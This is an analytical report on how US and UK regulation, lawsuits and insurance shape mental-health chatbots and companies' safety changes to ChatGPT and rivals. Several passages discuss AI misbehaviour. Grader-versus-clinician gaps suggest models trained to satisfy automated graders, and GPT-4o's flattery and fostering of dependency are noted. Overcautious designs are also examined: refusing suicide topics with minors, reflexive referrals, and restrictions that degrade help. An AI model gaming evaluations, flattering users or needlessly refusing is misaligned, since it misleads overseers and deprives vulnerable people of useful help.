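A woman who has been depressed for months could download either of the first two versions tonight. She could get the third only after a trial, an FDA decision and probably a prescription. The Federal Trade Commission could ask for scientific support for the claim about stress, but it doesn't review products before they launch. The Illinois ban on AI therapy might also apply to the third version, even if the FDA authorised it.

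The stress version could lose its status through careless marketing. If the company ran an ad in which a customer said the app had cured her depression, the FDA could treat that as evidence that the app is intended to treat depression. It is less clear whether the chatbot's own statements to users could have the same effect. In a passage about wearable sensors, the FDA says a product's functions and user interface, as well as its advertising, can disqualify it. A wellness wearable can suggest that a user see a professional, but the message cannot name a disease or call a reading abnormal.

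The FDA hasn't said that this passage applies to chatbots. If a company assumed that it did, its safest reply to someone who had barely slept or eaten for two weeks would be to suggest that she talk to a professional. It would be more useful to tell her that these can be symptoms of depression, and that depression is treatable.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which left out ChatGPT. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, told the panel that the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI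 for mental health.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the agency gave the panel. An adult with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, so a doctor prescribes a chatbot to use alone at home. The panel saw benefits, including earlier access to therapy for people in rural areas. It wanted the doctor to first examine the patient for other causes, such as substance use, and agree on a plan in case the symptoms worsened. Members also suggested a button that would connect the patient to more help with one tap.

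The panel wanted trials with participants who resembled real patients, and a better comparison group than people on a waiting list. It wanted researchers to measure daily functioning as well as symptom scores, and to count false negatives, the cases where the chatbot missed a danger. That last requirement would produce considerably better information than outsiders have about general-purpose assistants, because before selling a product, its maker would have to find out how often it misses a suicidal user.

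The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription. Members would consider this only for people already diagnosed with mild depression. They were much more worried about a chatbot that made diagnoses itself, because current systems can't reliably detect suicidality or rule out other illnesses. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by a clinician.

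### The Therabot trial

The best evidence for a generative therapy chatbot comes from Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson, one of its developers, told the FDA's advisers that early versions trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. His team then had experts write training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

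Michael Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group after four weeks. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points with Therabot and 0.1 without it, and the eating disorder group improved too. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average. The summary in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder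 risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) gives the trial the top rating for evidence.

That rating is generous. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points without treatment, which shows how much people can improve over a month for other reasons. Comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something attentive to talk to. Comparing Therabot with an ordinary assistant would be a much better test of whether the specialist training matters. The results also don't carry over to other chatbots. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a study of a different chatbot, for women around the time of childbirth, that found no improvement.

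The human supervision was also unusual. A classifier looked for signs of crisis, and staff read every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as one giving medical advice. This was the right way to run the trial, but the results don't show how Therabot would perform if a company sold it to a million users without staff watching.

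### Woebot and Rejoyn

Woebot was a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through replies its staff had written in advance. About 1.5 million people had used it by the time Woebot Health shut it down in June 2025. The company had sought FDA authorisation for a version that treated postpartum depression, which the agency had designated for faster review. Alison Darcy, the founder, told the news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She added that the agency had not worked out how to regulate the large language models the company wanted to use.

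Darcy's account is credible, though it comes from the founder of a business that failed. By 2025 Woebot also had to compete with ChatGPT, which could discuss any topic and did not need FDA authorization.

Rejoyn shows that a digital treatment for depression can get FDA clearance. The agency cleared it in March 2024 through the 510(k) route for adults aged 22 and over who also take an antidepressant. Over six weeks, patients do memory exercises with pictures of faces and take short therapy lessons. Otsuka, a large drug company, developed Rejoyn with Click Therapeutics and tested it in a trial of 386 people, some of whom used a sham app instead. Rejoyn's advantage over the sham narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis, but the FDA found the evidence as a whole sufficient.

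Money surely helped Rejoyn, but it was also far easier to evaluate than a generative chatbot, because every patient gets the same exercises, whereas a chatbot can say something new to each of them. The two cases therefore don't prove that the FDA favours drug companies over start-ups. Rejoyn also does not hold a conversation, so it avoids the hardest problem in this area, which is how to respond when a user mentions self-harm. Its safety information states that the app cannot alert a patient's doctor, and that patients should contact a professional or emergency services if they think of harming themselves.

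Click has since repeated the approach. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in October the FDA cleared Click's prescription app to treat the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, alongside a clinician's care.

### What the FDA has done since the meeting

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The agency states on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs a user towards an action and how harmful a wrong answer could be. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

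Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not address which functions are devices. That is the most important question for a company deciding whether to call its chatbot a companion or a treatment. The law firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

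The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets a few unauthorised products reach patients. A company can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while clinicians use its device within a Medicare payment programme. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The FDA expects the company to collect data and eventually apply for authorisation. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant in July.

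*Science & Tech Spotlight*, published on 20 November 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. That still appeared to be the case in early December. Two companies advertise that they have a designation for faster review, but this does not guarantee authorisation.

### How device status changes a lawsuit

Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies could use an authorisation to defend themselves against legal claims by people they harm. Whether that defence would work depends mainly on which regulatory route the product took to market.

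Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he sued the maker under New York law. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocked the claims. It reasoned that the FDA had reviewed the design in detail and the maker could not change it without permission, so a jury verdict that the design was defective would in effect impose a different state requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules and state law imposes the same duty.

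*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k). The Court let Lora Lohr's claims proceed because the FDA had only compared the pacemaker with earlier devices and had not required any particular design. Under this ruling, the makers of Rejoyn could still face an ordinary design claim.

A therapy chatbot would probably take the De Novo route, where the law is less settled. The FDA's requirements for a new category can be specific enough to block some claims. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court ruled that detailed FDA rules on tampon labels blocked a claim over inadequate warnings. But a court would be unlikely to protect the maker of a De Novo chatbot as broadly as the maker of the catheter in *Riegel*. Abrams's warning is therefore most relevant to premarket approval.

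A second protection is the learned-intermediary rule. The maker of a prescription product usually satisfies its duty to warn by warning the prescriber, who knows the patient and can explain the risks. The rule does not protect the maker if its warning was inadequate. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about an electroconvulsive therapy device, the Supreme Court of California allowed a patient to prove causation even if a stronger warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation. She could do so by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment.

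The rule would fit a prescribed chatbot awkwardly. A psychiatrist might see the patient once a month, while she talks to the chatbot every night, so the first signs that she is getting worse may appear in those conversations. The FDA's advisers wanted prescribers to receive data on use, which would help but would also leave the psychiatrist open to blame for missing something in the data.

Neither federal preemption nor the learned-intermediary rule helps a general-purpose assistant. The FDA has not approved ChatGPT's design, so there is no federal requirement for a state verdict to contradict, and enforcement discretion doesn't create one. If OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a medical device, it also can't use a defence that Congress wrote for medical devices. The learned-intermediary rule fails because nobody prescribes ChatGPT, and advising users to consult a professional does not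 put one between them and the company.

### Whether the rules reward disclaimers

Critics can argue persuasively that these rules reward companies for disclaiming treatment. A company that says its chatbot treats depression must pay for trials and wait for the FDA, while one that says its chatbot is not a therapist can launch immediately. Even if the first company gets a 510(k) clearance, it remains exposed to most lawsuits. Users don't respect the distinction between the two kinds of product. Peart and colleagues note that among people in the Mental Health UK poll who used chatbots for their mental health, two-thirds used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app.

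Ash, a consumer app from Slingshot AI, is close to the stress version of the hypothetical chatbot. Thomas Hull, a psychologist who spoke for the company at the FDA meeting, said the app offers real benefits at low risk and repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, replied in effect that the category is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She is right about users, and a disclaimer they read on the first day will do little to help if their condition later worsens. Brooke Trainum, who works on practice policy at the APA, said at the same meeting that people often ignore frequent alerts.

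Disclaiming treatment makes it harder for a company to get insurance coverage for its chatbot. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, said that payers tend to cover prescription digital treatments the FDA has cleared but do not yet cover standalone conversational tools. A start-up that wants insurers to pay therefore has a good reason to seek FDA authorisation. OpenAI has much less reason, since it already sells subscriptions to people who want help with other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

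The main reply to the critics is that the FDA doesn't have to accept a disclaimer. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it. The agency softened its position six months later, when it revised its wellness guidance to include a similar wristband as an example of an acceptable wellness product, provided the readings were valid.

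OpenAI knows from its own estimate that some ChatGPT users are suicidal, but that knowledge alone is a weak basis for the FDA to infer that the company intends ChatGPT to treat people. Under the FDA's regulations, a company does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised device merely because it knows that clinicians use it that way. ChatGPT has no authorisation, so this exception doesn't cover it, but the exception shows that the agency is reluctant to rely on knowledge alone. When the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as nicotine-delivery devices in the 1990s, it relied on their design as well as on what the makers knew. The Supreme Court rejected the attempt in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, and it did not decide whether intent can exist without a health claim.

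Design is better evidence of intent to treat, but the FDA would have to choose carefully which features to count. A chatbot that leads someone through eight weekly sessions for depression and tracks her symptom scores looks like a treatment. But asking a user whether he is thinking about suicide is no more than a trained layperson would do. If the FDA counted that question as evidence of intent to treat, companies would have a legal reason to stop their chatbots from asking it, even though it is one of the most useful things a chatbot can say.

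The critics are largely right about how the rules work today. The FDA has the legal authority to treat a product as a medical device despite a disclaimer, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have used that authority against a general-purpose assistant. It could regulate one function of ChatGPT as a device without regulating the rest. This would be difficult in practice because a general-purpose assistant has no separate therapy function, and the same model that writes a cover letter also responds when a user mentions being better off dead.

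### The British approach

British device law also depends on what a product is for. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define the intended purpose of most devices by what the manufacturer says in its labels, instructions and promotional material. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), therefore has less room than the FDA to infer a purpose from how people use a product. But the MHRA rejects a statement that software is not a medical device if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

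In February 2025 the MHRA published guidance for digital mental health products. Under the guidance, a product's status as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much the software does. A page of fixed advice about low mood is unlikely to be a device, but software that assesses a user's symptoms and tailors treatment to them probably is.

A British company may also find the process easier once its product counts as a medical device. For the lowest-risk class, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. Products in higher classes need certification from an independent body. Limbic, whose chatbot gathers information from people referring themselves for talking therapy on the National Health Service, obtained this kind of certification in 2023. Its chatbot helped people reach a therapist, which is much easier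 to show to be safe than replacing one.

British law has no counterpart to *Riegel*. In *Wilkes v. DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, the High Court treated compliance with device regulations as relevant evidence that a product was not defective, but not as a complete defence. The maker of a certified chatbot could therefore lose a case even after presenting evidence of its safety testing.

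## How legal risk changes a company's chatbot

Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI introduced parental controls, began moving distressed users to a different model, retrained its default model, started estimating users' ages, withdrew GPT-4o and launched a separate ChatGPT for teenagers. Over roughly the same period, it went from facing one suit over a user's death to facing more than 50 over deaths and other harms. The suits probably caused some of these changes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the timing makes it seem, because newspapers, senators, clinicians and unhappy customers were also pressing the company.

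### From legal advice to the reply

When someone sues a chatbot company, its lawyers first review what the product did and advise the company on what to change. Attorney-client privilege usually keeps that advice out of court and the news, so the public sees only the measures that follow. These range from changes that barely affect a conversation to ones that end it.

Rewriting the terms of use has the least effect on what a chatbot says. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policies, which forbid people to use its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, replied that the rule wasn't new and that the model would behave as before. A woman who asks whether she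 should stop taking her antidepressant will still get an answer, but she may be breaking the terms by relying on it. OpenAI has already cited its terms in court to argue that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT.

The policy's wording hasn't deterred plaintiffs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. OpenAI has also announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload medical records and get personalised advice. The Star reported that Sam Nelson's parents want a court to pause it. The policy makes more sense as a way to allocate blame than as a description of how people use the product.

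Behaviour rules matter more because the company trains the model to follow them. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec to have ChatGPT support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. In one sample reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI over people that it is there to add to what people offer, then asks what makes talking to AI feel easier. Such a reply lowers the risk of a lawsuit over dependency and is also a decent thing to say to a lonely person.

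The rules for minors are blunter. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) ranked teen safety above privacy and freedom. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s, even in creative writing. A teacher who received a poem about wanting to die would ask the student about it, but a chatbot that strictly followed Altman's rule would decline to discuss the poem.

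OpenAI turns its rules into detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and uses these guides to train and grade the model. The guides can make the model more legally cautious without anyone deciding that it should be. If a guide treats every referral as a good reply, the model will learn to refer more people, including those who mainly need to talk. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions, which teaches the model to help as much as it safely can. GPT-5 may therefore give a partial answer to a risky question that an older model would have refused.

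OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's replies and blocks those that break its safety rules, with stronger protection for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admitted that these classifiers had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and said the company was adjusting the thresholds.

Routing changes which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass a conversation to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety rules more consistently. The reply is probably safer, but the voice changes just after the user has disclosed something painful. Users who chose the original model for its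 warmth may feel that they have been handed over to someone else.

Age limits affect people who never mention distress. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is active and the age the owner gave. If the model judges that the owner is a minor, ChatGPT limits depictions of self-harm, romantic role play and some other content. It applies the same limits when the company isn't confident about someone's age. An adult mistaken for a teenager can confirm their age with a selfie, which is a small burden for most people but a larger one for someone who came to ChatGPT because it felt anonymous.

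In August 2026, OpenAI went further with a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the ban covers terms of endearment and that teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break. These rules address many of Megan Garcia's complaints about Character.AI, although she never sued OpenAI.

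The most drastic measure is to withdraw a feature. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day at first. Ending these chats removes the risk that they will harm minors, but also any help they gave to those who had confided in nobody else.

### What OpenAI reported in October 2025

OpenAI released the update from its main retraining effort on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and published the results on 27 October. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the effort.

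The company measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often live replies broke its own guidelines, compared with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. An automated grader scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic.

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Replies that met the guidelines in the automated test, before and after |
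|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

These are large improvements, but failures on emotional reliance fell by 94% in the automated test, from 50% to 3%, and by only 42% in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians should have seen the larger improvement, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the automated test's baseline, the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians and the automated test rated different conversations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap is what one would expect if training had taught the model to meet the automated grader's criteria more than the clinicians'.

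An "undesired" reply is one that departs from OpenAI's guidelines. These figures don't measure whether users felt better, called anyone or stayed safe. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult conversations, so a 9% failure rate in the suicide test doesn't mean that 9% of replies in ordinary conversations about suicide are undesired.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. This result is harder to interpret than earlier ones because OpenAI did not give the starting rate, which could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Anthropic gave both rates, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Peart and colleagues cite these figures, but their own tests found much weaker performance by several models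 when signs of distress emerged gradually.

Publishing such numbers now carries a legal risk of its own. The eight states that sued in October 2026 accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety, and Bernard and Hendrix list the app's age rating and a pledge to spend more on safety research among the evidence. Plaintiffs could also cite a published success rate that turned out to be wrong. A cautious company might therefore publish less, which would make its chatbot harder for others to check.

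### The dates side by side

| Date | Legal or political event | Change by a company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI publicises a pop-up that directs users to a suicide lifeline |
| April 2025 | None directly relevant | OpenAI reverses a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering |
| Early August 2025 | None against OpenAI over a user's death | OpenAI adds break reminders; GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which soon returns for paying users |
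| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26th); a senator investigates Meta's chatbot rules | OpenAI publishes its safety plans (26th); Meta says it will train its chatbots not to discuss suicide with teenagers (29th) |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens its inquiry (11th); bereaved parents testify in the Senate (16th) | OpenAI starts routing sensitive chats and introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 (13th) | OpenAI updates its default model (3rd) and rewords its usage policies (29th); Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
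| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI (6th) | Character.AI's ban takes full effect (25th) |
| December 2025 | New York's companion law already in force | Anthropic describes Claude's suicide and self-harm safeguards and publishes test results |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1st); Garcia settles | OpenAI begins age prediction (20th); Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters |
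| February 2026 | A judge coordinates the California cases (3rd) | OpenAI retires GPT-4o (13th) and announces trusted contacts (27th) |
| May 2026 | Sam Nelson's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI describes safety summaries (14th) |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; other states investigate it | No comparable change apparent |
| August 2026 | Meta settles states' claims over teenagers' use of social media | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (18th) |
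| September to early December 2026 | California's governor signs Adam's Law; eight states and then California sue OpenAI; parents sue Google | No comparable change apparent |

Google is harder to fit into this sequence. Its published guidelines for Gemini already say that the app should not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a suit by North Carolina parents whose 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with the company's AI. The suit is only weeks old, so it can't yet explain much about Google's product.

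### Did liability cause the changes?

The timing of OpenAI's first announcement is the most suggestive. The company published its safety plans on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more now. The lawsuit may have hurried the announcement, but so may a long article about Adam Raine's death that *The New York Times* published the same day.

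The Raines' lawsuit probably didn't start OpenAI's project to retrain the model, though it may have brought the project more staff or a tighter deadline. In early August, three weeks before the suit, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it was already developing better ways to detect distress. By the time the Raines sued, more than 90 physicians were advising the company. The retrained model came out 38 days after the suit, which is very little time to plan and carry out a project involving 170 clinicians.

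Legal risk could still have been an earlier cause, since a company can respond to possible liability before anyone sues it. Judge Conway had let Garcia's case go ahead in May, and a lawyer at OpenAI could have read her order as a warning.

OpenAI's choice of measures is also what one would expect if lawsuits decided which projects came first. The Raines asked for age verification, parental consent and alerts to parents, and within five months OpenAI had introduced parental controls, alerts and age prediction. In August 2025 it had also raised the idea of a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT. No plaintiff in the complaints described here asked for that, and OpenAI's safety updates of February, May and August 2026 don't mention it. Lawsuits aren't the only possible explanation, though, because parental controls are much easier to build than a national therapy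 service, and senators and child-safety groups wanted them too.

OpenAI did not adopt the Raines' request that conversations end automatically. Its May 2026 update instead describes de-escalating, refusing to give dangerous details and guiding people to support. In August 2025, when Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations, it explicitly directed them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. A company concerned only with avoiding the next lawsuit might have chosen to end these conversations automatically.

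Altman has come closest to admitting that caution shaped ChatGPT's replies. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful with mental health issues. The fuller text, in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, includes his acknowledgement that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. This is good evidence that the company knowingly gave some users worse replies to reduce a risk to others. It is much weaker evidence that liability influenced the decision, because he gave the seriousness of the issue as the reason and didn't mention the lawsuit.

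California's evidence code stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The Raines, who are suing OpenAI, could therefore try to use the October update to ChatGPT to show that a safer design was feasible. The court expected mass producers to keep improving their products anyway, because leaving a defect in place would bring more suits. OpenAI has indeed kept changing ChatGPT, but its lawyers have good reason to want each change described as ordinary progress.

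GPT-4o's retirement shows that a company's stated reasons may not be enough to tell whether legal risk influenced a decision. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't mention the lawsuits, most of which concern that model. But OpenAI retires models fairly routinely, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 followed a month later. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to developers, which is odd if it considered the model too dangerous to offer, though developers' own apps would put some distance between the company and the user.

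The retirement has nonetheless been useful in litigation. When Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI's spokesman said the conversations had taken place on an earlier version that was no longer available. This doesn't show why the company withdrew it. For GPT-4o, age prediction, safety summaries and ChatGPT for Teens, the only public evidence linking the change to a lawsuit is its timing.

The evidence that legal pressure changed a chatbot is stronger at Character.AI. When the company ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, credits the litigation, according to The Star, but she said so while persuading Nelson's parents to sue. The ban came a year after Garcia's complaint, by which time other families had sued, the FTC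 had demanded information and two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. Legal and political pressure together probably caused the ban, but it is impossible to say how much Garcia's suit contributed.

Press coverage explains the change at Meta better than lawsuits do. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to refer them to expert resources instead. That rule would produce replies close to the bare referral in the cover-letter example, which suggests that a scandal can make a chatbot's replies defensive, just as a lawsuit can.

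Anthropic provides a rough comparison because the chatbot lawsuits that Peart and colleagues list are against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. Anthropic still built a suicide classifier and improved its models' responses. By March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude showed crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back. Ethical commitments or better models may explain this. But Anthropic was also under outside pressure, since it could see its competitors being sued and received a letter about teenage suicides from Senator Cassidy. The comparison suggests that OpenAI would have made some improvements without being sued, though perhaps more slowly.

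Securities filings wouldn't explain why an engineer changed a classifier, even though companies have a reason to be candid in them because investors can sue over misleading omissions. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing became public in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out risks ranging from human extinction to the reputation of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. Companies list risks broadly to protect themselves, so even a specific warning about vulnerable users would show only that lawyers had considered the danger.

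Internal documents would be far better evidence. A memo in which a company rejected a warmer reply as too risky in court would show that legal risk changed that reply, though privilege could keep the memo from being disclosed. The coordinated California cases may eventually produce some internal documents.

### How insurers add to the pressure

Most businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays for bodily injury claims and the legal defense against them. Fenwick explains that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add.

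Policyholder Pulse identifies three insurance exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. It would almost certainly exclude a family's wrongful-death claim over a chatbot's replies. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, so the same claim might still be insured. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for product liability.

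Companies without an exclusion can still expect a dispute over coverage. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* predicts such disputes in cases like Garcia's. SDV's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* sets out some of the questions, including whether the harm counts as an "occurrence", which in these policies essentially means an accident, and whether suicide breaks the chain of causation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided such a dispute over a chatbot suicide.

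The families' most damaging allegation, that a company knowingly loosened its safeguards, could also make it harder for them to collect damages. If OpenAI did so, as the Raines allege, an insurer could argue that the death was no accident and refuse to pay, because California law forbids insurers to cover wilful acts. OpenAI could probably pay a judgment itself, but a start-up might not be able to, and a family who proved deliberate wrongdoing could then be unable to collect.

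Specialist insurance for generative AI is starting to appear. S&P Global quotes the chief executive of Testudo, which sells it, as saying that many insurers don't realise they could be exposed to claims like those against OpenAI. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that other insurers are wary of covering AI or want to exclude it altogether.

Insurers that do offer cover want evidence that the company controls its risks. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, which includes attempts to make the system misbehave. Little public information exists on what insurers ask about suicidal users. An underwriter could easily check that a company has a suicide classifier, an age check and a record of crisis referrals. It would be much harder to check whether a frightened person got a useful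 reply, so insurers may reward the same things as the referral statutes.

This pressure probably matters most to small companies. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that losses could exceed insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), but the warning is about catastrophes, and the company has billions of dollars. A ten-person firm with a journaling app could go bankrupt defending one suit. If its insurer adds CG 40 47, the firm's safest option is to stop the app from discussing suicide at all.

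### The pull towards warmth

Liability alone would probably make chatbots much colder than they are, but companies also want people to come back. The Decoder describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. Seven months later, in a post published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention. Both statements could be sincere, since different teams may have written them, but the leaked paper helps the states' argument that OpenAI set out to build dependency.

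The two pressures conflicted in October 2025. *The New York Times* later reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" that month, telling staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users and setting a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman explained the restrictions and, in the same message, announced that OpenAI would relax them in most cases because, he said, it had mitigated the serious mental health issues. He also promised erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). OpenAI had retrained its default model only eleven days earlier and had not yet published the results.

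Avoiding lawsuits was probably not the company's top priority, since it announced that it would lift restrictions while the Raines' case was pending. Altman may have believed that better detection made the old restrictions unnecessary, which would be a good reason to lift them, but competition clearly gave him another reason. The company faced seven more lawsuits about three weeks later.

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) links the change to user feedback that ChatGPT had become less expressive and lost some of its charm. Many users objected to the routing in particular. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed in September that another model was answering some of their messages, and complained that OpenAI was overriding a choice they had paid for and treating ordinary emotion as a symptom. Turley replied that the switch was temporary and applied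 to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

These users had a fair complaint. Someone who is grieving but not suicidal gains nothing when the chatbot's tone changes halfway through a conversation, and he may learn not to bring up sad subjects with it. But the lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's warmth was part of what made it dangerous. A user who is growing dependent on a model is badly placed to judge whether he should lose access to it, and his objection would sound much like the grieving user's. OpenAI could have addressed the grieving user's complaint by telling users, without being asked, when it switched models and why.

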